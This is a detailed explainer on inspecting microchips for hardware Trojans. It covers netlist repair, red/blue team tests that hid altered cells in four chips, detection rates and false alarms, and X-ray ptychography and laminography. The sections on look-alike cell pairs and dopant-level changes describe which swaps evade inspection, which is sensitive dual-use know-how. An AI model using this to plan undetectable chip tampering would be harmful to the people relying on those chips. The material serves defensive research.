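A mistake early in the process tends to cause others. Uneven milling leaves residue on the surface, which can collect charge under the electron beam and spoil the image. The segmentation program then misreads the wires, and the netlist has a connection that the chip doesn't. Karadağ and colleagues found that most segmentation methods assume clean images and almost all netlist analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, though neither assumption holds for a real chip.

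Spare samples help here too, because a connection that dust covers on one die may be visible on another. Karadağ and colleagues still expect manual correction to be unavoidable. Zhang, Trindade and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Error Detection in Integrated Circuits Image Segmentation*, call the need for experts to check results by eye a major bottleneck in large-scale industrial use.

Some errors are easier to find in the netlist than in the images. In *Reversing the Clock*, Tommasone, Karadağ and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for repairing such errors. After tracing the connections, they run a few basic checks on the netlist. A net with two gates driving it often means a false short. A net with nothing driving it may be broken, or may be an input from outside the circuit. Gates that drive the power or ground wiring are rare enough to check by hand. They correct the layout at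 these places, trace the connections again, and repeat until the netlist stops changing.

The method was used on a commercial 450 nanometre chip with three metal layers and wires hundreds of nanometres wide. The aim was to recover the network that carries the clock signal, which keeps the circuit's parts in step. Every flip-flop, a small circuit that stores one bit, needs a clock, so the share of flip-flops connected to the recovered network is a convenient measure of its completeness. The network reached 1,290 of the chip's 1,346 flip-flops. The other 56 were on 50 disconnected fragments, mostly because of opens or shorts still in the netlist.

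That was good enough for their purpose of learning how the designers had laid out the clock. Someone looking for a hardware Trojan would have to go back to all 50 fragments, since a Trojan needs only a few gates. This was also a very easy chip by modern standards.

Electrical checks on the recovered circuit find connections that make no electrical sense. A hardware Trojan is a working circuit, so it would normally pass these checks, and only a comparison with the design would reveal it. Correcting the recovered layout also carries a risk. If two wires are joined in the layout but separate in the design, an inspector may blame a speck of dust and separate them, even though they really are joined on the chip. It is safer to recheck the image, or examine another sample, before changing anything.

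### A 14 nanometre chip with a known design

In *Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction of the Front-End-of-Line and Middle-of-Line*, Udelhoven, Baur and colleagues (2021) delayered and photographed the transistors (the front-end-of-line) of a fairly modern 14 nanometre FinFET chip, along with the contacts and short connections just above them (the middle-of-line). They rebuilt the layout file from the images and reported a 100 percent match with the original. They describe this as the first reconstruction of these layers at that node. Only four of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed deal with FinFET nodes.

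The result covers part of a chip. The paper's abstract describes this part as "a large region of interest" but doesn't give its dimensions, so it is hard to say how much circuitry the match covers or how the effort would grow for a whole die. The reconstruction also stops below the main wiring layers, so it shows which transistors and local connections are present but not how the cells connect across the chip.

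The chip was a custom design, and the team measured the match against its layout file, which they call the golden design. The match shows that the images contained enough detail to get every shape in those layers right, at least in that region, and the team calls this a "critical first step" towards checking a full chip. It is weaker evidence that the method could recover an unknown circuit, where nobody could check a doubtful feature against the design. Because the chip was expected to match, the result also doesn't show how often the process would miss a deliberate change.

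### Can other people repeat the results?

Karadağ and colleagues looked for the code, images and other materials behind the 187 papers in their review. Only 31 papers had made any public, and two of these shared the same material, which left 30 sets to examine. Five sets were no longer accessible and one was only partly available. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on any set before giving up on it. They got all 20 available tools to run, but only 6 ran without problems.

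Of the 187 papers, 18 had available materials, working tools and testable results, and the assistants reproduced the key results of seven, or 4 percent of the total. Most of the other 180 offered nothing to test, so their results may still be correct. Attempts failed mainly because something was missing, such as the images, the marked answers or the program that calculated the score. Some of the seven papers don't deal with photographs of chips, but with reconfigurable chips, where the circuit comes from a configuration file, or with the analysis of existing netlists.

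Secrecy accounts for some of this. Materials were published for 10 percent of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7 percent of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19 percent of the rest. SAMSEM is more open than most, since Gehrmann's team released the trained models and scripts, but for legal reasons they couldn't release the images of 13 of their 14 chips. Other researchers can therefore run the program on their own images but can't repeat the test that produced the 0.72 and 5.53 percent figures.

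Karadağ and colleagues suggest using chips whose designs and manufacturing rules are open-source. Researchers could prepare and image these chips in different ways and publish the images with the correct layout. That would give everyone the same test, with answers that don't depend on a person's guess about whether two wires touch.

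## How often does inspection catch deliberate changes?

At a security conference in 2023, Puschner and colleagues presented a test using the four chips they had photographed from behind. They hid 40 changes among 3.4 million standard cells, and the people searching for the changes found 37. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first test, went back to the same images and found that the detection rate depends heavily on which cells an attacker changes.

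### Forty changes in four chips

The researchers split into a red team, which made the changes, and a blue team, which looked for them without knowing what or where they were. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the design files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and still had the files. He changed a few cells in each design, and the blue team searched for differences between the altered files and the real chips.

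Changing the design file instead of the chip is a fair way to test a comparison. If the file lists a NOR gate where the chip has a NAND gate, the mismatch is the same as if a factory had swapped the gate in the silicon.

Each file had ten changes at random positions, according to *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. In four of them, the file listed a filler cell where the chip had a working logic cell. Filler cells contain no logic and only close the gaps in a row of cells, so to the blue team it looked as if somebody had added circuitry. The other six simulated replaced cells by listing a different logic cell of the same size as the one on the chip.

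Steffen Becker, a co-author of the test, said in an interview with COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that added cells are the most likely form of a Trojan. He is not the Becker who led the doping study.

The changes were simpler than a real attack because Moos placed them at random and they didn't have to do anything. An attacker would choose cells that matter and try to pick replacements that are hard to notice. The blue team also checked only the cells. Most Trojans in researchers' benchmark designs would affect the cells, but a factory could reroute a wire between two existing cells without changing either one.

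### Matching each cell to its picture

The comparison used only the position, outline and name of each cell from the layout file. The first step was to work out which pixels belonged to which cell. Software read the corners of every outline from the file, and a stitching program supplied the position of each image in the mosaic. The analyst then marked the chip's four edges in the images, and the software mapped the file's coordinates onto the images, with the mirroring and perspective correction needed for images taken from the back of the chip.

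Small offsets remained after that. To correct them with *ChipSuite*, the code that the Bochum group released on GitHub under the account name emsec, the analyst looks at about every fifth picture, notes how far the outlines sit from the visible cells, and enters the offsets in a table that the software uses to correct the rest. The 28 nanometre chip packs 1.47 million cells into 0.96 square millimetres, so the average cell covers about two-thirds of a square micrometre, and an alignment error of less than a micrometre can put the outline around the neighbouring cell.

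To find added cells, the software looked for vias, which appear as bright round spots from behind, because filler cells have almost none. Wherever the file listed a filler, the software reduced the noise in the picture, kept only the brightest pixels and looked for spots of the right size. It then checked that the picture had enough contrast and that each spot's brightness faded outward as a via's does. If any spots remained, it flagged the cell.

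The analyst sets the thresholds by hand. The instructions suggest starting low enough that a single bright pixel flags a cell for review, then raising the threshold until there are fewer false alarms. They also advise spending no more than a day on this. A higher threshold makes it easier to miss a real via, and analysts who don't know where the changes are can't tell when they have raised it too far.

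Replaced cells are harder to find because both the expected cell and the actual one contain vias. For these, the blue team used template matching, in which software compared one reference copy of each cell type with every other cell that the file gave the same name. If the file calls a cell a NOR but the chip has a NAND there, the cell looks unlike the other NORs. Some different cells look similar overall, so the team also reduced each cell to a mask of its vias and compared the masks.

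This procedure compares each cell with a reference copy from the same chip and uses the design file only for the cell names. An inspector can therefore do it without the foundry's drawings of each cell's interior. But if a factory altered every copy of a cell type in the same way, every copy would still match the reference. The choice of reference was also a weakness, because according to Dorschel and colleagues the software used the first copy it came across.

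### What the blue team found

The results come from the slides that Puschner and colleagues presented at a hardware security conference.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
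| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found every change on the three larger nodes and every added cell on all four. The only changes it missed were three of the six replaced cells at 28 nanometres.

Each chip had only six replaced cells, so finding all six on one chip is weak evidence of a low miss rate. A method that missed 40 percent of replaced cells would still find all six about one time in 21. Finding all 18 replaced cells on the three larger chips is stronger evidence, since a method that missed 15 percent would find them all only about one time in 19. At 28 nanometres, three misses out of six are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

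The software raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells, but real changes were much rarer. At 65 nanometres, 10 of the 16 cells it flagged were real changes, compared with only 7 of 367 at 28 nanometres. Someone has to check each flagged cell, and Steffen Becker told COMPAMED that analysts could quickly sort out the false alarms by hand. At a minute per cell, checking the 28 nanometre list would take about six hours, much less time than the microscope needed to take the pictures.

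False alarms did not rise steadily as the features shrank. The 90 nanometre chip had more than twenty times as many as the 65 nanometre chip, although its cells are larger and should be easier to see. The number evidently depends on image quality and on how different the library's cells look from one another, as well as on feature size.

Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms, nearly a third. Ruhr University Bochum notes that a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nanometre chip. The average cell on that chip has about a seventh of the area of one on the 90 nanometre chip, so a speck of the same size covers about seven times as many. These cells should be flagged, because nobody has seen them. If an analyst dismisses the alarm as dust, that part of the chip remains unchecked.

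The university expects machine learning, a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips to improve the detection rate. According to Steffen Becker, such a microscope costs millions of dollars, and the method is so complex and expensive that it is worthwhile only when somebody already has a concrete suspicion.

### A better detector for the same images

The 2023 test did not establish why inspection missed the three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The images of that chip were noisier, and its cell library was larger and more complex, so there were more chances for two cells to look alike. A better microscope would help if image noise caused the misses, but might not if the cells looked too similar.

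Dorschel and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing as much noise as they could. They reduced each cell to a list of the positions of its vias, which stand out even in poor images. At 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, they found the vias with a simple brightness threshold, as the blue team had. This no longer worked at 28 nanometres, so they used a method that treats the image as a landscape in which bright pixels are high ground. The software floods the landscape, slowly drains it, and records how long each island stays separate before joining another. Noise produces small islands that soon merge, while vias stay separate for a long time. The method took 20 hours on a laptop for the 28 nanometre chip.

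They also replaced the old single-copy reference. For each type of cell, the software picked 50 copies at random, aligned their vias, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dust or a Trojan in one copy therefore has little effect on the reference. The researchers checked each reference by eye and had to correct fewer than 10 percent.

The rule for flagging a cell also changed. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it looked too unlike the reference for its named type, whereas the new software flags a cell if the reference for another type fits it better. For example, a bright speck on a NOR gate may look like an extra via. No reference has a via there, so they all fit slightly worse and NOR remains the best match. A NAND gate in the same place would fit the NAND reference better, so the software would flag it.

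Dorschel and colleagues then ran the new detector on the six replaced cells in each of the four chips.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, 2023 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Missed, 2026 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, 2026 method | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new detector found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the 2023 software had missed, so the images contained enough information to find those three. The researchers write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two, since the number at 40 nanometres rose from 11 to 16.

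The 65 nanometre result is much worse. The software mistook many bright artefacts in those images for vias, and fewer than one flagged cell in 800 was a real change. Template matching did well there because it also uses the grey pattern of the insulating trenches between transistors, which stands out in those images. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they fail for different reasons. An inspector who reviews every cell flagged by either method must check the false alarms from both. Reviewing only the cells that both methods flag shortens the list but misses any change that either method fails to flag.

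Unlike the first test, the second was not blind. Moos, who had altered the files, was one of the researchers, and the 2023 paper includes pictures of changed cells. The new method has few settings that anyone could have adjusted to fit the known answers, but a fresh set of hidden changes would test it better.

### Cells with different functions that look the same

The new detector found the replaced cells because Moos had chosen them at random, and two cells chosen at random usually look different. To find out what would happen if an attacker chose carefully, Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types in each library that perform different functions but have the same width, so one could replace the other.

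Each pair's similarity score is the number of matching via positions divided by the number of distinct via positions in the two patterns. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 distinct via positions, 12 of which match, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

Most pairs are easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre libraries, and 0.5 for the 28 nanometre library. Five pairs in the 28 nanometre library scored 1, compared with one pair each in the 90 and 40 nanometre libraries. No pair in the 65 nanometre library scored above 0.97.

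At 28 nanometres, four of the five identical pairs consist of a buffer and an inverter. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The pair at 90 nanometres is also an XOR and an XNOR. At 40 nanometres, the pair is a cell that always outputs 1 and a cell that always outputs 0.

To see how often such swaps would escape, the researchers took the ten most similar pairs on each chip. They treated every copy of each cell as though the file had given it the name of its partner, and counted how often the software failed to object:

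- At 90 nanometres, the template matching from 2023 missed almost all the swaps in all ten pairs. The new detector missed almost none, except in the one identical pair.
- At 65 nanometres, the new detector missed about 20 percent or fewer of the swaps in eight of the pairs, and about half in the other two.
- At 40 nanometres, no method could distinguish the constant 1 from the constant 0. The new detector beat the older methods on most of the other pairs.
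- At 28 nanometres, the via masks from 2023 failed on all ten pairs. The new detector missed a large share of the swaps in the five identical pairs and did much better on the rest.

The perfect 2023 score at 90 nanometres therefore depended partly on which cells were swapped. Template matching would have missed most swaps between the most similar pairs, and Moos's six random swaps evidently didn't include one that both steps of the comparison would have missed.

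The share of cells that an attacker could swap unseen depends on the chip's design as well as on its cell library. The 28 nanometre library has the most identical pairs, with five, but the nine cell types in them account for about 9,600 of that chip's 1.47 million cells, or 0.7 percent. The single identical pair at 90 nanometres accounts for about 8,300 of 453,850 cells, or 1.8 percent, the largest share on any of the chips, because that design uses XOR and XNOR gates heavily. At 40 nanometres, only 31 cells belong to the identical pair.

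The sample is also only limited evidence that look-alikes become more common as features shrink. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that tighter packing makes cells more regular and predict that this will continue at more advanced nodes. But they studied one library per node, and the 40 nanometre library had the fewest highly similar pairs of the four. They also cite an earlier study of a 55 nanometre library that found no identical via patterns, although its researchers warned that many cells looked similar. The evidence for a trend comes mostly from one 28 nanometre library. Even there, one of the five identical pairs includes a buffer that occurs only once on the chip, so the software could not check its via pattern against other copies.

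The team also showed that an attacker could use such swaps to break the security of a processor design, though they did not manufacture that processor.

Electrical tests might catch some of these swaps, though Dorschel and colleagues did not examine this and expect it to be hard. It may be easier than they expect, because replacing a gate with its opposite flips a signal all the time, and manufacturers' tests look for permanent faults in the design's own gates. An attacker could try to keep the change dormant until a trigger arrives, but the researchers say this would require replacing many more cells. The attacker would then need enough suitable look-alikes in the right places.

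### Would sharper images help?

Sharper images would reduce false alarms and help distinguish cells that are similar but not identical. But Dorschel and colleagues point out that a method that uses only vias could not distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places, even with perfect sample preparation and no noise.

Two cells with different functions must still differ somewhere, in their transistors, their dopants or the wiring inside the cell, but an inspector may not be able to see the difference at a reasonable cost. Some of the pairs with identical vias have small differences in other structures, which a method that uses the whole image might detect. The researchers are unsure whether these differences are large enough to help with individual cells in real images.

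Inspectors could also strip the chip from the front down to the lowest metal layer and photograph the wiring inside the cells. This could distinguish some pairs of cells, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nanometres. The researchers expect little or no difference on this layer between the XOR and XNOR at 90 nanometres because their contacts are in the same places. Preparing the chip from the front is also harder, and the software has to compare the outlines of wires instead of a list of points.

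Imaging that shows the dopants could in principle distinguish some of the look-alikes. The researchers suggest using it for extra assurance where the stakes justify the expense. They doubt that a skilled person would do better than software on the existing images, and nobody could check every cell of a large chip by eye.

### Leaving the look-alikes out of the design

The problem is easier to avoid during design than to solve during inspection. Chip designers can give their software a list of cells not to use, and the software builds the same logic from other cells. Dorschel and colleagues listed the nine cell types from the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. Each type came in eight variants, so the list had 72 entries.

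They then compared a processor core built with and without the list. The restriction added overheads of 0.013 percent in area, 0.022 percent in power and 0.047 percent in timing.

This works even though an attacker can still get the forbidden cells from the foundry's library. Suppose a type of buffer looks like a certain inverter, and the design uses neither. If an attacker puts that inverter on the chip, the file will list a different-looking cell at that location, so the detector can notice the change.

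The overhead figures come from a slow core, designed to run at 50 megahertz. Most of its signal paths have time to spare, so the software can easily substitute other cells. Designers of fast chips choose buffers and inverters carefully to move signals quickly, so forbidding several of them could add more overhead there. Designers also have to apply the defence before sending the design to the foundry, so it can't protect chips that already exist.

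A designer needs to analyse each cell library only once. One way is to photograph a chip that uses it, as in the 2023 test. If the foundry's design kit gives the positions of the vias in each cell, the designer can calculate the scores from those positions instead.

Dorschel and colleagues would like foundries to go further and require that no two cell types share a via pattern. They also mention a proposal to build tiny optical markers into the cells, so that inspectors could tell the types apart with an infrared microscope. Their first recommendation, however, is that companies authenticate the files they send to the foundry, restrict access to them and log changes, because the swaps they worry about begin with somebody changing a file.

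### Changes to doping alone

Neither the 2023 software nor its successor would detect a change that affected only the dopants. Both rely on vias, or on vias and the insulating trenches around the transistors, which a doping change can leave as designed. None of the 40 changes in the test was of this kind, so the detection rates don't apply to such changes.

Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes Georg Becker and his co-authors, who published the idea of dopant-level Trojans in 2013, as writing that these would resist even fine-grained optical inspection and comparison with a clean chip. Dopants are hard to see because there are so few of them. Sugawara and colleagues give a ratio of about one dopant atom for every 240 silicon atoms in the slides for their 2014 paper. They could hardly tell differently doped regions apart with an optical microscope on their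 test chip, which had 180 nanometre features.

Under an electron microscope at 100 and 400 times magnification, all the contacts looked alike. At 1,500 times, the contacts of normal p-type transistors, which have p-type dopants in an n-well, were white, and contacts with the other three combinations of dopant and well were black. From 6,000 times upward, each of the four combinations had its own shade.

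A quick look at 1,500 times magnification finds only some dopant changes. If an attacker gives a p-type transistor n-type dopants, the inspector can see its contact turn from white to black. If the attacker gives an n-type transistor p-type dopants, its contact stays black, and only a higher magnification shows the difference. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates on their process would need 77 pictures at 1,500 times. At four times that magnification, it could need more than 1,200.

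The test chip was originally meant to stop people from copying circuits. Its cells all have the same layout, and only the dopants determine which logic function each one performs, so a rival who photographs the chip can't read the design. The researchers point out that a company may want to keep anyone from reading the dopants in its own circuits, but still let inspectors read them wherever an attacker may have changed them. They left open whether any technique could do both.

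The researchers' chip had ten copies of each of ten versions of this cell, and they knew where each version was. They did not measure how many altered transistors an inspector would miss when searching a whole chip without knowing where to look.

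## How do X-rays image a chip's interior without stripping it?

The blue team's photographs showed the standard cells from behind but almost none of the wiring that connects them. X-rays pass through all of a chip's layers, so one series of measurements can give a three-dimensional image of the wires, vias and transistors. Much of the published work on imaging chips with X-rays comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which runs the Swiss Light Source synchrotron, and its partners at the University of Southern California.

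X-rays penetrate a chip because they interact only weakly with matter, which also makes strong X-ray lenses hard to build, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*. No X-ray lens can resolve features as small as a chip's, so the researchers use ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the image from many overlapping diffraction patterns.

### Recovering a picture from diffraction patterns

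Ptychography needs a coherent beam, in which the waves stay in step across the beam's width, as in a laser. A synchrotron produces one by accelerating electrons almost to the speed of light and deflecting them with magnets. The Swiss experiments used X-rays with a wavelength of about 0.2 nanometres, much shorter than any feature on a chip.

As the beam crosses the chip, each material absorbs some of the X-rays and shifts their phase, the position of the waves' crests. Many samples absorb so little that the phase shift gives much stronger contrast (Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues, 2026, in *BeST*). The waves interfere behind the chip, and a detector several metres away records a diffraction pattern of bright and dark patches.

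Finer details spread X-rays over wider angles. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes an early setup with a target resolution of 13 nanometres and a wavelength of 0.21 nanometres, which needed the detector about 7 metres from the sample. At that distance, 13-nanometre details spread the X-rays over roughly 11 centimetres.

The detector measures how bright the waves are but not their phase. A computer would need both to calculate the waves backwards to the chip in one step, because many different objects could have produced the same brightness pattern.

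Levi and Aeppli, who led the American and Swiss sides of the project, explain the solution with a simple case. Two points in a wide beam produce the same pattern wherever they are, so the pattern gives their spacing but not their position. If they are inside a narrow slit, the slit's pattern mixes with theirs, and the combined pattern changes when the points move. In ptychography, the edge of the beam acts as the slit. A motorised stage moves the chip in steps smaller than the beam's width, so every part of the chip contributes to several patterns, each time from a different place in the beam.

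Leaving out corrections for stray light and fluctuations in the beam, the brightness of the pattern at stage position t<sub>j</sub> is

I<sub>j</sub> = |F[P(x − t<sub>j</sub>) × O(x)]|<sup>2</sup>

Here P is the beam's profile, O is the chip's effect on the wave at each point x, and F is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave just behind the chip into the wave at a distant detector. The software knows every I<sub>j</sub> and has to find O. It usually has to find P too, since nobody knows the beam's exact shape. A typical procedure has five steps:

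1. The software starts with a guess at the chip and the beam.
2. For one stage position, it multiplies the two and calculates the wave that would reach the detector.
3. It keeps the phase it has calculated but replaces the calculated brightness with the measured one.
4. It calculates this corrected wave backwards to the chip and adjusts both guesses to fit.
5. It moves on to the next, overlapping position, and goes through all of them again and again until the calculated patterns agree with the measured ones.

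Reconstructing a chip's interior from X-ray measurements takes a lot of computing. For a 16 nanometre chip, *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes 2,000 views, each with 200 stage positions and 1,000 rounds of adjustment.

The resolution is limited by the widest angle at which the detector still receives a usable signal, by noise, and by how precisely the instrument measures the chip's position. The Swiss instruments track that position with lasers to within nanometres. The width of the beam and the size of the steps don't limit the resolution, so a beam 2 micrometres wide can produce an image with details a hundred times finer than its width.

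### A pillar cut from an Intel processor

A single X-ray picture shows all the chip's layers on top of one another. To separate them, the researchers use tomography. They rotate the sample, take a picture at each angle and combine the pictures into a 3D image, as a hospital CT scanner does. This works only if the beam can get through the sample at every angle. In these experiments the X-rays penetrated about 30 micrometres, so a chip 10 millimetres wide is more than 300 times too thick edge-on.

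In 2017 the team avoided this problem by cutting a cylinder about 10 micrometres wide out of an off-the-shelf Intel Pentium G3260, a 22 nanometre FinFET processor. They reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometres in every direction. According to *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, the narrowest lines in the image were about 45 nanometres wide, and some connections could be followed right through the volume. Levi and Aeppli write that the images also showed flaws in the vias and roughness where the copper met the insulator.

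The transistors were less clear than the wiring, and IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* called the image of individual devices fairly blurry. The wiring was clear enough for the team to study chips whether or not they knew the design.

Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports an imaging time of just under a minute for a square 5 micrometres wide. This was probably the time for one view, since a full scan takes hundreds. When the same group later scanned a 10 micrometre pillar from a 16 nanometre chip, they took 914 views at 90 seconds each, about 23 hours of exposure in total.

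### Tilting a flat chip

A chip is thin and wide, which suits laminography. The researchers tilt the chip so that the beam crosses its layers at a slant, then rotate it about the axis perpendicular to its face. They also move it sideways to bring each part under the beam. The idea dates from 1974, but using it at this resolution required a new microscope and new software.

In the 16 nanometre experiment described in 2023, the angle between the beam and the rotation axis was 61 degrees. At that angle, the beam's path through a flat layer is about twice the layer's thickness (1/cos 61° = 2.06). The path length doesn't change as the chip turns, and it is the same in the middle of a large die as near its edge. If the silicon is 20 micrometres thick, the beam crosses about 41 micrometres of it, and about a quarter of the X-rays get through.

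Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, used this method on a 16 nanometre FinFET chip 2.5 millimetres square. They first scanned a 300 micrometre square at a resolution of 500 nanometres, which took 30 hours. They then chose a circle 40 micrometres across from this overview and scanned it at 18.9 nanometres, which took 60 hours. The finer scan consisted of 2,872 views with 485 diffraction patterns each, about 1.4 million in total. The images showed the wiring down to the lowest metal layer, and they compared them with the mask layout files and with electron microscope images.

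Because of the tilt, the beam never travels along the layers, so no view shows them from the side. Each view measures one flat slice of the volume's Fourier transform, which describes the volume as a sum of waves running in every direction. As the chip turns, the slices cover everything except a cone around the vertical. At a tilt of 61 degrees, that cone extends 29 degrees from the vertical and contains about an eighth of all directions. The missing waves run almost straight up through the chip and carry much of the information about where one layer ends and the next begins.

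Holler and colleagues filled the gap using their knowledge of the materials and a procedure that favours uniform regions with sharp edges. The vertical resolution was still worse than the horizontal, which was visible when they compared the images with tomography of the same part of the chip, cut out as a pillar.

Filling gaps with assumptions can also introduce mistakes. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged a 130 nanometre chip in a laboratory, but their software merged some neighbouring vias because it penalised rapid changes between high and low density, such as those along a row of vias. An inspector could mistake the merged vias for a short circuit. An assumption taken from the design file would be riskier still, because it could make the image look more like what the designer expects.

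Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* reports an outside assessment of laminography by Baohua Niu, an engineer at Intel's foundry business. He put its best resolution at four or five times worse than that of a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. But the slice shows a depth of only 10 to 30 nanometres, compared with up to 5 micrometres for X-rays. Niu thought the X-ray images would make it easier and faster to locate faults.

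### A fake wiring pattern in the design file

In *Chip Scan* (2020), the Swiss and American team of Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues tested whether software could use such images to check a chip against its design. They took a horizontal cut through the M1 metal layer in the image of the 16 nanometre chip. The software marked everything above a certain density as metal, producing a two-tone map of the wires. In the portion they checked, the connections matched those in the GDSII design file.

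They then replaced a small part of this layer in the file with a fake wiring pattern. A program that compared the file with the X-ray data found the mismatch. They report that it could efficiently detect wrong patterns with various amounts of metal, as well as places where the metal was missing.

As in the red team's test, the researchers changed the file rather than the chip. Unlike that test, this was a demonstration that did not measure reliability. The researchers knew what they had changed and where, and they give no count of misses or false alarms. Levi and Aeppli write that the flaw was "immediately obvious" when they compared the file with the chip, so it was probably not a hard case. The long wires in this layer are 576 nanometres apart, about 30 times the scan's resolution. An attacker might move a single via or reroute one short wire, and the test does not show how often the program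 would find a change that small.

The 40 micrometre circle was also small, at about 0.13 percent of the area that held the blue team's 1.47 million cells on the 28 nanometre chip.

X-ray images would also show a rerouted wire, which the blue team's check of the cells could not detect. They might help tell look-alike cells apart too, because some of the pairs differ in the lowest metal layer, which X-rays can image without stripping the chip from the front. The Swiss and American researchers did not try this.

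Holler and colleagues propose using the same microscope to detect dopants by X-ray fluorescence, in which atoms struck by X-rays emit their own X-rays at energies that identify the element. They expect this to help tell transistor types apart, but *Chip Scan* contains no image made this way.

### Two limits on resolution

The first limit is the number of photons. For a given volume of a thin sample, the number of photons needed rises as the inverse fourth power of the resolution r, as Levine and colleagues note:

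N ∝ 1/r<sup>4</sup>

A small cube of material of width r scatters an X-ray wave whose height is proportional to the cube's volume, r<sup>3</sup>, so the brightness straight ahead is proportional to r<sup>6</sup>. A smaller cube scatters over a wider solid angle, proportional to 1/r<sup>2</sup>, so the total number of scattered photons is proportional to r<sup>4</sup>. A cube half as wide therefore scatters a sixteenth as many photons, and the beam has to be 16 times as intense, or the exposure 16 times as long, to scatter the same number.

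Improving the resolution from 18.9 nanometres to 4 takes about 500 times as many photons for the same volume, because the number needed rises with the fourth power of the improvement. *Chip Scan* predicts that better synchrotrons and optics could together supply 10,000 times as many usable photons. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so the paper predicts a resolution of about 2 nanometres in the same 60 hours.

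The second limit is depth of field, the thickness of sample that stays in focus. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-field multi-slice ptychography*, give the general relationship as

T<sub>max</sub> ≤ c × r<sup>2</sup> / λ

T<sub>max</sub> is the greatest thickness that ordinary ptychography can handle, λ is the wavelength, and c is a constant that researchers have put anywhere from 1 to 5.4.

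The limit arises because the waves spread while they are still inside the chip, whereas the ordinary method treats the chip as flat and adds up everything along the beam's path. A detail of width r spreads the waves by an angle of about λ/r, where λ is their wavelength, so after a distance T they have moved sideways by about T × λ/r. Once this exceeds r, which happens when T is greater than about r<sup>2</sup>/λ, the detail blurs into its neighbours.

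With a wavelength of 0.2 nanometres, the formula gives these thicknesses:

| Resolution | Thickness if c = 1 | Thickness if c = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 nanometres | 1.8 micrometres | 9.7 micrometres |
| 4 nanometres | 0.08 micrometres | 0.43 micrometres |

At a resolution of 19 nanometres, the larger value for depth of field covers several micrometres of wiring. Holler and colleagues calculated that depth of field would have limited their 2019 scan to 12 nanometres, so it was not yet the main obstacle. At 4 nanometres, the depth of field is about 23 times smaller, and even the larger value is less than half a micrometre.

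Software can extend the depth of field, which a stronger beam does not do, by treating the sample as a stack of thin slices. It calculates how the wave passes through the first slice and spreads across the gap to the second, continues this way to the detector, then works back through the slices to correct each one. Hu and colleagues write that this approach has extended the depth of field about tenfold with visible light, X-rays and electrons. It takes more computation because the software must solve for a separate image of each slice.

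### Reaching 4 nanometres

The Swiss instrument's resolution improved by only one or two nanometres after 2017, and in 2021 a new project began to find out why. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the researchers got their first clue when they shortened the exposures and the diffraction patterns became sharper. The beam had been wobbling, which blurred the long exposures. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues' *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography* reports instabilities of 20 nanometres, five times the width of the details the team eventually resolved.

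Each short exposure collected too few photons to reconstruct an image, so the team used burst ptychography. At every stage position, a faster detector takes many frames lasting a few milliseconds each. The software estimates where the beam was in each frame and adds together only the frames in which it was in the same place, because adding all of them would bring back the blur. Each group then has more light than a single frame and little of the blur. Mixed-state ptychography, an older technique that tries to work out the beam's movement from a single blurred exposure, gave a clearly worse image in the team's comparison on a chip.

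To extend the depth of field, the team changed how it combined the views into a volume. Ordinary tomography smears the picture from each angle back through the volume along straight lines. The team instead used filtered back-propagation, which calculates how the X-ray wave would have looked at each depth inside the sample, bringing each depth into focus in turn. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, report that this extends the depth of field at least tenfold without dividing the sample into slices, even for chips, which scatter X-rays strongly. A tenfold increase from 0.43 micrometres gives 4.3 micrometres, compared with a sample just under 5 micrometres across.

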